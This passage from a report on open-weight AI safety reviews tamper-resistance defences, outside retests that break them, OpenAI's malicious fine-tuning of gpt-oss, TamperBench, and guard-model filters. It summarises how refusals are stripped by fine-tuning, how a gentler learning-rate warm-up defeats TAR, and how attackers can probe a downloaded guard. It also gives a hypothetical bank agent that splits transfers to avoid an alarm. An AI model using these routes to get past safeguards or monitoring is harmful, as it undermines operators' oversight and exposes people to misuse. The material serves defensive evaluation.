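Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. RepNoise's developers, for instance, reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. Casper and colleagues put the best result in tests by other researchers at several hundred fine-tuning steps. The gap looks larger than it is because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps, each of which can include many examples. At 64 examples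 a step, 10,000 examples take about 156 steps.

TAR's developers reduced their claim about how much fine-tuning it can resist, and the difference in units does not explain the change. They had claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, according to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps. That version cites Qi and colleagues and thanks several of them for discussions.

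Qi and colleagues began by repeating the developers' own attacks. Fine-tuning software usually shuffles the examples into a random order, so results can vary between runs. In RepNoise's original tests the shuffling was off, so each attack could have only one outcome. Qi and colleagues turned it on and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as one with no defence. They did the same with three attacks on TAR. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on the biology questions back to about 45%. In the new tests, the most successful run of each attack brought accuracy above 60%.

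The original figures were within the range of the new results, so the developers had not misreported anything, but they had measured only one or a few outcomes of a process that varies widely. An attacker can try several times and keep the best result. For example, if an attack works one time in five, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

Other small changes had similar effects. Some attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training software with a widely used package, keeping the same settings. TAR also failed much more consistently when they raised the learning rate more gradually at the start. The training records showed that in the attacks TAR had resisted, the gradients were enormous for the first few steps. The resulting changes to the weights probably damaged the model, and a gentler start avoids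 this. TAR therefore protected the model mainly at the beginning of an attack, and its developers had not tested attacks that began gently enough.

The format of a test can change the result even if nobody modifies the model. The standard test asks a multiple-choice question and compares the probabilities that the first token of the reply is A, B, C or D. On this test, the first TAR model scored about as well as random guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's conversation format, let the model reply freely, and had people or GPT-4o identify which option it chose. Its accuracy rose above 45%. TAR's developers later found that biology text had contaminated the first version's retain set, and they released a second version that did not have this problem.

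Rosati and colleagues later compared ten earlier defences on the same test. They fine-tuned each model at several learning rates and counted the training steps until it answered more than 60% of the biology questions correctly. The table gives some of the results.

| Safeguard on Llama 3.1 8B | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at a middle rate | Steps at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
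| None | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | Not reached in 510 | 33 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 76 | 66 |

Three of these defences appear to work if tested only at the lowest rate. At the other two rates, TAR took roughly four to seven times as long to break as the model with no safeguard, and the others took at most about three times as long. Rosati and colleagues had an interest in showing that rival methods fail, but RepNoise, which Rosati's own group had developed earlier, did no better than the rest. O'Brien and colleagues' model with strongly filtered training data lasted longest of the ten, but it too passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest rate.

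The comparison between safeguards in Rosati and colleagues' test is more informative than the absolute numbers. The unprotected Llama model started at 48% and reached 61% within ten steps, while O'Brien and colleagues measured 72% for Llama 3.1 8B with no fine-tuning. The models in Rosati and colleagues' test were therefore probably learning, in part, how to answer questions in that format. *TamperTest*, a newer testing framework, tracks a model's safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, which shows more than a count of steps does.

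All of these tests used fine-tuning, the kind of attack the defences were meant to stop. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that defences trained against fine-tuning can fail against changes that take less compute and involve no training.

### The cost in ordinary ability

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR reduced accuracy by an average of 10.6 points on subjects it was supposed to leave alone. Outside testers found larger losses. In the table, the Llama 3 8B results come from Qi and colleagues, who tested the second version of TAR, and the Llama 3.1 8B results come from Kuo and colleagues, who trained the defences themselves. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

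| Model and safeguard | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | MMLU | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TAR | MMLU | 68.0% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM | MMLU | 68.0% | 63.0% |

Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the fall from 68.0% to 47.4% removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. This probably overstates the damage that TAR does when its developers run it. Kuo and colleagues trained for 750 rounds to protect refusals, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues used 100 rounds and shorter simulated attacks for the same purpose.

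MMLU can understate the damage too, because its questions are multiple choice and a model only has to pick a letter. Mathematics and programming tests require it to write out an answer, and Qi and colleagues found that the TAR model often wrote nonsense, even in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The second version, which had fixed the problem with the conversational format, was much worse in this respect than the first. It seems to have hidden the model's knowledge of dangerous biology more thoroughly by damaging its other knowledge of biology as well.

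The model also became less safe in ways that a developer testing only for biological weapons would have missed. It complied with 22% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a general test, before TAR and 32% afterwards. TAR's training had concentrated on biology, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the model lost some of its earlier refusal training in the process.

Losses like these make TAR hard to adopt. The safeguard makes the model less capable for every user, including the great majority who would never attack it, and users can easily switch to a competitor's model without it. SEAM's loss of five points is easier to accept, but still substantial for a developer trying to match the best closed models.

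### Is a hidden ability bound to come back?

A more general objection is that these methods must fail because training a finished model can make knowledge hard to reach but does not erase it from the weights, and someone with the weights will eventually recover it.

There is good evidence that some of these methods leave the knowledge in the model. In Rosati and colleagues' test, a model that had unlearned biology with ELM needed only 3 to 27 more training steps than one that had never unlearned anything, which is hardly enough to learn the subject afresh. The first TAR model answered many of the biology questions correctly as soon as testers changed the format, which it could not have done without the knowledge. But this evidence covers only particular methods, and Casper and colleagues think tamper-resistance training might work better if developers ran it for longer, started it during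 pretraining, or simulated a wider range of attacks. They also allow that there may be a fundamental limit to what training after pretraining can remove. Rosati and colleagues' proof does not establish such a limit, because it concerns safeguards that slow fine-tuning, not whether knowledge can be removed from a finished model.

The second half of the objection depends on what counts as failure. Qi and colleagues point out that some safes are certified to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a safe is useful even though a burglar with more time could open it. Similarly, a safeguard that added months of work or a large expense to an attack would be valuable even if attackers eventually broke it. It would deter people with little skill or money, and defenders could use the delay to prepare.

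Current methods provide nothing like that. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' study cost about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, 300 steps would cost $6. For a model 30 times as large, the cost would be about $180, assuming the same number of steps and a cost per step that rises in proportion to size. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to pay this cost, because anyone can copy the altered model.

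These estimates could be badly wrong for frontier models. Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing refusals from GLM-5.3, which had no special protection against tampering. The forum post's writer knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed to alter a model changes with its size. If the number rose steeply, a defence that looks weak on a model with 8 billion parameters might make altering one with a trillion very expensive. If it fell, the largest models would be easier to alter than the step counts from small ones suggest. Good training data may also cost an attacker more than computing, although Casper and colleagues regard that as an open question.

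Both Qi and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues suggest that a safeguard too weak to stop a determined attacker could still stop an honest operator from removing it by accident. This more modest aim seems achievable, but TAR has not achieved it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text from its retain set, which contains only material the model was supposed to keep, it regained most of its accuracy on the dangerous questions.

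## Testing a model as others could modify it

Before releasing a model, developers usually test how often it refuses harmful requests and how well it answers questions on dangerous subjects. The results are a reasonable guide to what customers can get from a hosted model, because customers use much the same version that was tested. But someone with harmful intent can modify an open-weight model after the developer has tested it.

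Testing a model only as released can understate what it could do once modified, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows. One of OpenAI's tests asks for long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon, and experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored roughly zero because it refused to answer, but an attacker can change that cheaply. When OpenAI trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, the copy scored higher than the experts.

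Tests of the released version are still useful to honest operators, who run the model as published and want its refusals to hold. But to learn what a malicious user could do by modifying the model, a developer has to modify a copy and test it.

The developer also has to do this testing before release, because open-weight models "come with no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Anthropic published its tests of an altered GLM-5.3 about a month after Z.ai released the weights, early enough to warn defenders but too late to affect Z.ai's decision to release them.

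### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few outsiders have.

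The researchers first trained a copy of the model to stop refusing requests. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and lost no general ability. Next, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions and web browsing. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures because the model had trailed experts most in this skill in early experiments.

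For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept separate professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

The researchers compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, the leading open-weight models of mid-2025. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals.

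| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | About the same |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

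SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Even with the extra training, it was still worse than the experts at finding errors in procedures.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with much less than $1 million could probably have obtained a large part of it.

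The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did not try the browser in 74% of cases. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early.

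Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts unnoticed on a private copy of some software, but probably not against a live system.

### How the results affected the release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either subject. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned model's score. The researchers say these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

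The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The researchers used harmful training to produce a worst-case version of gpt-oss, but compared it with ordinary versions of the other models.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because o3 may itself have been close to the High level. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find and fix errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended heavily on the model's weakness at this task.

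METR reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight and considered a ninth only partly addressed. Among the changes, OpenAI corrected an early version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and retested all the models. It also added the training on flawed procedures after METR asked for practice material closer to that test.

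But the review was narrow. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account, and it removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

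OpenAI partly addressed the most important recommendation, which was METR's request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, but they cannot tell how far either model was from the level that would have stopped the release.

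The results are also specific to a model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. The same procedure could lead a developer to withhold a stronger model.

### TamperBench

OpenAI's study covered one model and used private training methods, so other developers cannot repeat it exactly. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that runs the same attacks on any open-weight model, which makes models and defences easier to compare.

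These tests cover nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate an honest operator who fine-tunes a model on harmless data, by changing either all the weights or a small add-on. Two more make the same changes using harmful data. Another fine-tunes the model on harmful examples in several languages, and three combine harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques. The last alters the model's internal calculations while it runs, without changing the weights.

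The success of an attack depends on settings such as the learning rate, as Qi and colleagues found when they retested earlier defences. TamperBench therefore makes 40 attempts with different settings for each combination of model and attack. It scores the altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing it is. It also gives the model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The final result is the highest harm score among the attempts that satisfy:

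ability after tampering ≥ 0.9 × ability before tampering

A model that scored 45% on the ability test before the attack must score at least 40.5% after it. This condition excludes attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests but leave it too damaged to be useful. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18%, down from 59%.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and every one had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Each worst-case score is the highest of 40 imperfect measurements, which probably inflates it a little, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

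One of the jailbreak methods was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for the two ordinary kinds of harmful fine-tuning, so a standard technique would work almost as well for an attacker. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, but much less. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless changes and 0.85 after malicious ones.

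Two larger models were no safer after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. This is some evidence that refusals are not harder to remove from larger models, although it does not show how the resources needed for an attack grow with model size.

### How the defences did

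Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that developers had tried to make resistant to tampering. The TAR version reduced the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but it scored only 18% on the ability test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four of the defences left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' ability to between 7% and 9%, yet the average harm score after an attack was still at least 0.70.

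These last results show a weakness in TamperBench's scoring, which compares a defended model's ability before and after an attack. An attack can therefore count as successful even if the defence had already ruined the model. A model that gets 7% on a general test may write convincing answers about weapons, but those answers are unlikely to be much use. The harm scores for CTRL and T-Vaccine therefore probably exaggerate the danger, though hardly anyone would want to use such damaged models.

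Defences did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and data with 2% harmful examples. After the researchers searched for the best settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. A variant of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The full-strength attack produced scores of at least 0.82 in every case.

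This suggests that some models can be protected against accidental damage. That is more useful to honest operators, whose training data may include a few harmful examples by accident, than to anyone worried about hostile holders. The protection can still reduce a model's ability substantially. Booster lowered the ability of Llama 3 8B Instruct by eight points, even with the improved settings.

The published TamperBench results cover only defences that preserve refusals. A model trained on filtered data needs a different test, in which the tester tries to teach it the subject removed from its training data and measures what it learns, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

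### Choosing the attacker's budget

The result of any tampering test depends on how much the tester spends, so a safeguard could pass a low-budget test and fail a high-budget one. The fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' study cost about $200 by one estimate, Anthropic spent about $4,400 on GLM-5.3, and OpenAI assumed a budget of at least $1 million.

Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure an attacker's resources in different ways, including training steps, tokens, computing and effort. Training steps vary in size. Money is easier to understand, but prices change and a skilled attacker wastes less of it. Neither measure includes expertise, and Wallace and colleagues thought that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes profiles of different kinds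 of attacker as a basis for decisions before release.

Developers should base the test's budget on the resources of the most capable person or group likely to alter the model and share it. The budget of a typical malicious user would be too low, because most such users can download a copy that someone else has altered.

That group need not have bad intentions. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights, which others could train further for harmful uses. OpenAI's study excluded this case. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base, so the improvement between them suggests how much a well-resourced developer can add with later training.

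Testers also have to choose which changes to try. Fine-tuning has received most of the attention, but Casper and colleagues list several other ways to weaken a model's safety, including merging it with another model, removing some of its weights and storing the weights less precisely. Trying every combination would be impractical, and nobody yet knows which attacks a tester can safely leave out.

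### Improvements after release

The weights stay the same after release, but people find better ways to use them. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above those its developer advertised. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer a question and vote, but this did not help. They concede that more elaborate software for dividing up tasks might help, as might training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

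A developer can allow for such discoveries by releasing a model only if its worst-case results are well below the danger level. The right margin is a guess, because it depends on methods that do not exist yet. If the developer keeps the danger level secret, outsiders cannot tell whether there is a margin.

Search tools raise a similar problem. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser during both training and testing, so the results cover the tools available in 2025 but not later ones. For models trained on filtered data, even the effect of current search tools is uncertain. Casper and colleagues know of no direct comparison between a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject and one that has it on complex, realistic tasks where both can search the web. They expect the knowledgeable model to search better, as human experts do. If the other model does almost as well with search, a test without search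 would greatly overstate the value of filtering.

Other people also build new models from the release. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Running all nine TamperBench attacks with 40 attempts each would take 360 runs per model, or 72 million runs for 200,000 models. Many of these models are probably so similar to their originals that testing the original would be enough. Models that someone has merged or trained for new abilities are more worrying, and a platform would first need a way to find them that takes little compute.

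### What developers report

Few developers publish tests of altered models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten families of language models from 2025. Among organisations that had released language models that year, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and chose each one's most downloaded model.

The documentation for six of the ten families mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Only gpt-oss had a report of tampering tests, and no family's documentation mentioned training to resist tampering. The documentation for the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures.

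The survey measured what developers wrote, and some may have done work they did not describe. But data filtering was also less common than the figure of six suggests. The documentation for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had no more than three sentences on the subject, and some of the other descriptions were about safety examples added late in training. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary evaluations.

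Reports from 2026 describe extensive safety testing, but mainly of models as released. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports tests of a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters. Each model received 88 sets of safety tasks in chat. The models also acted as agents in 311 tasks, which included malicious requests and hidden instructions.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters. The company rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and loss of control, meaning that the model does not materially add to the threats already posed by comparable open-weight models. For biology, it compared the released version with 12 other open models, and Beam ranked eighth of the 13 on a molecular biology test. Outside companies tested Beam's resistance to adversarial prompts and its cyber abilities. The report's table of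 contents lists no section on adversarial fine-tuning.

Beam's biology scores may also understate what an altered copy could do. On three of the four knowledge tests, Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers. On the fourth, it also reported accuracy with refusals excluded. Doing the same for all four would have been an easy improvement, though it would not show how much capability more training could add. The company filtered its data for sexual content and personal information, and plans to add filters for individual harms in future models.

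A simpler argument may be enough for weaker models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model with gpt-oss-120b and two other open models on chemistry and biology. The coding model did no better than the others, so its developers concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. This argument is reasonable when someone has already tested one of the comparison models after tampering, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. It cannot justify releasing a model more capable than any other open model, and tampering tests matter most for such models.

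*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of risks and possible safeguards, recommends that developers test how a model performs after adversarial fine-tuning before releasing it. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the rules in mid-2025, they found no common standard for when developers could safely publish weights. After very little testing, one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

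## Filters and file checks for operators who want them

An honest operator can restore much of the protection that a host provides. A clinic, school or small company that runs a downloaded model also runs the software around it, so it can check every question and answer. It also has to make sure that the downloaded files are genuine and safe to open, which customers of a hosted service never have to do.

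### A guard before and after the model

The usual filter is a guard model, which is normally smaller than the main model. The operator's software sends each user's message to the guard first. If the guard flags the message, the user gets a prepared reply. Otherwise the main model writes an answer, and the software sends both the message and the answer to the guard before showing the user the answer.

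The guard needs only the text, so it works the same way whether the main model is hosted or downloaded. An honest operator can therefore easily use query filtering with a downloaded model.

A filter that checks only finished answers makes the user wait for the whole answer. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's family of open guard models, which includes a version that scores each token as the main model writes it. This version is somewhat less accurate than the one that reads whole answers, but it can stop a bad answer partway.

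An operator who has the weights can also use probes like Anthropic's, which need the main model's activations, something customers of a hosted model cannot see. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested a guard of this kind on two models and found that it wrongly flagged only 0.04% and 0.01% of answers to harmless questions. However, each main model needs a newly trained probe, while a separate guard can stay in place when the operator changes models.

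### Fixed categories and written policies

Older guards sort text into categories that their developers chose. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has more than a dozen, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and "specialized advice", which covers medical advice. A clinic that left that last category on would block many of the answers it wanted the model to give. The clinic could turn the category off, but then the guard would no longer check medical advice.

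Qwen3Guard has nine categories and three levels of severity: safe, controversial and unsafe. To find the controversial cases, its developers trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient, and labelled text controversial where the two disagreed. Operators can treat controversial text as unsafe by using strict mode, or as safe by using loose mode. IBM's Granite Guardian also checks whether an answer agrees with the documents given to the main model, which is useful for a service that answers questions from its own leaflets.

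Newer guards classify text using a written policy that the operator supplies with it each time. OpenAI released two in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which it made by further training its gpt-oss models. They reason about how the policy applies before giving a label. The operator can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the guard.

The guard also shows its reasoning, which helps staff see why it blocked a message. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. Staff should therefore treat it as a clue rather than a record of how the guard decided.

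Shieldstral, a filter from the French company Mistral, applies an operator's rules without writing out any reasoning. The operator asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence, and the filter returns the probability of "yes". Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that the filter did better with detailed policies than with short ones.

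The two designs differ greatly in how much computing they need. Suppose the main model's answers average 300 tokens and a reasoning guard also writes 300 tokens for each check. Checking both question and answer would triple the text the computer has to generate. Shieldstral would add one token per check, although an operator with ten rules would need ten checks for each question or answer. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics processor, or on an ordinary processor if there are few messages. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard needs a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed.

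OpenAI reduces the cost of its internal version by having smaller classifiers choose what it examines, and by sometimes running it after the user has received the answer. Even so, Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that this kind of reasoning has used up to 16% of the company's total computing in some recent launches.

### How accurate the guards are

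Most published scores come from the guards' own developers. They usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful messages that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Two public test sets appear in both Qwen's report and OpenAI's. One is ToxicChat, which contains questions people asked an open-source chatbot, and the other is a moderation set that OpenAI published in 2022.

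| Guard | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 set | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8% | 79.5% | Qwen Team |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 68.9% | 68.8% | Qwen Team |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 82.8% | 81.3% | Qwen Team |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9% | 82.9% | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3% | 82.9% | OpenAI |

The larger OpenAI guard is no better than the smaller one on these tests, so a small operator loses little by choosing the cheaper model. Qwen3Guard's two modes differ more from each other than most of the guards do, because the test sets use different definitions of harm. On a third set, strict mode scores 91.4% and loose mode 76.0%.

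Qwen3Guard's headline figure overstates the performance an operator would get. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version on seven English sets of user messages, but that average uses whichever of the guard's two modes did better on each set. An operator has to pick one mode, and with either one the average is about 86%. That is slightly below the 87.0% reported in the same table for PolyGuard, a rival open guard.

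Guards that read policies do worse when they have to apply several policies at once. In an internal OpenAI test that counted an answer as correct only if every label was right, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, the 20b version 43.6%, and OpenAI's unreleased internal guard 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores. If the test had ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each one. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

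Other developers have reported better results with many rules. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that its own 8-billion-parameter guard was 88.4% accurate at telling whether a text breaks any of 51 to 100 rules, and 77.2% accurate at naming exactly which ones. In *Shieldstral* (2026), Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues at Mistral likewise claim that a small guard that reads policies can match much larger ones with fixed categories. These tests use different rules and texts, so the scores don't show which guard is better.

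Outside tests are scarcer, and they often come from groups promoting a guard of their own. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a competing method, measured gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at 91.9% accuracy in one setting. SingProbe's developers found that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 0.06% of harmless questions and 0.07% of the answers. But most of those questions were about mathematics, programming and school science, which are easy to recognise as harmless. Llama Guard's low score on ToxicChat suggests that it may also raise few alarms because it misses a lot of harmful content.

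A written rule is unlikely to solve the problem of borderline messages. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written policies, examined a sample of GPT-5.5's mistakes on the most important rules. In 54% of those mistakes, the model had reacted to words associated with a rule without checking whether the rule's conditions applied. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than the guard models that small operators can run.

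Open guards have another weakness that none of these scores measures. An attacker can download the same guard, try thousands of messages against a private copy, and send the operator only the one that worked, so the operator's limit on attempts would not help. A custom policy or threshold makes this harder because the attacker has to guess it. Anthropic's unpublished classifiers do not have this problem.

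### The Columbia Convening's map

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco to discuss what operators of open models needed. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of this Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, came out in June 2025. It maps the available tools by type of harm and by stage of work, from collecting data and tuning a model to filtering, evaluation and monitoring.

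The map shows where an operator would have found little help. It lists many tests for harmful content but few tools for monitoring a model in use. For bias, it lists datasets and evaluation tools but nothing for tuning, filtering or monitoring. The filters for child sexual abuse material mostly compare files with known images, so they miss new or computer-generated ones. Defences against hidden instructions in documents were mostly research prototypes.

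Of the 20 filters that François and colleagues compare, 13 work only in English, and most cover only text. Developers had little guidance on choosing or testing them. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, a summary of the meeting, also lists high running costs and a shortage of expertise as problems, and says participants wanted a "cookbook" of practical steps.

Appearing on the map does not mean that a tool works. For example, the map includes TAR, which held up poorly in outside tests. François and colleagues acknowledge that many tools in a similar catalogue from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, rely on faulty or discredited measures.

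They argue that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. The same model can be acceptable in a homework app and dangerous in a hospital, depending on who uses it, what it can do and who checks its answers. They add that the system also affects people who never use it, just as a car design that protects the driver may endanger pedestrians.

Agents are models that take actions such as sending messages or making payments. François and colleagues imagine a bank's agent that avoids the alarm that a $30,000 transfer would trigger by making three transfers of $9,999. A filter that examines one action at a time would pass each transfer, so the operator needs a check on the whole sequence.

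This view is convincing for honest operators, who were the Convening's main focus. The Convening covered accidental harm and misuse by people with little skill, but not data poisoning or backdoors. The view applies much less to a hostile holder of the model, who can leave out every check. François and colleagues themselves call the safety of the underlying model crucial.

### What has been built since

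The main organisation to come out of this work is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. Its backers include OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, and its president, Camille François, is first author on the proceedings. ROOST is therefore a useful source on what tools exist, but not an independent judge of how well they work.

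ROOST started by buying the technology of a startup called Cove and helping Discord publish its own tools, according to the Institute of Global Politics' *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey*. Osprey applies an operator's rules to events as they happen, for instance by blocking an account that sends the same link to hundreds of people. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users. Staff use Coop to review flagged material, and an operator can run it on its own machines, as ROOST's *Coop 1.0* explains.

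The organisation also runs a Model Community, which collects open guards and examples of well-written policies that small teams can adapt. Its models include gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and a guard from the Canadian institute Mila that detects signs of suicide risk. ROOST (2026) describes another, CoPE-B, as a guard that accepts long policies without generating hundreds of tokens for each decision.

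These releases fill several of the gaps from 2024. Operators can now write their own rules, Shieldstral handles images, and Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, though it may not be accurate in all of them. Independent evaluation has improved less. Ponak writes that a guard can score well on a standard test because its built-in judgement matches the test's rules, then fail when an operator's rules differ. ROOST did not announce a study of the accuracy of tools for detecting child sexual abuse material until November 2026, according to the list of posts with its *Coop for Kyodo*.

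Coop and Osprey are also designed mainly for online platforms where users post material and contact each other. They would be more than most small organisations need to supervise one chatbot.

### A clinic that runs its own model

Suppose a small clinic runs an open model on its own computer to answer patients' questions about appointments, medicines and test preparation. It does this to keep medical records in the building. The clinic now has to supply the protections a hosted service would have included.

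| Protection | What the clinic sets up | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Login through the patient portal | The portal's supplier |
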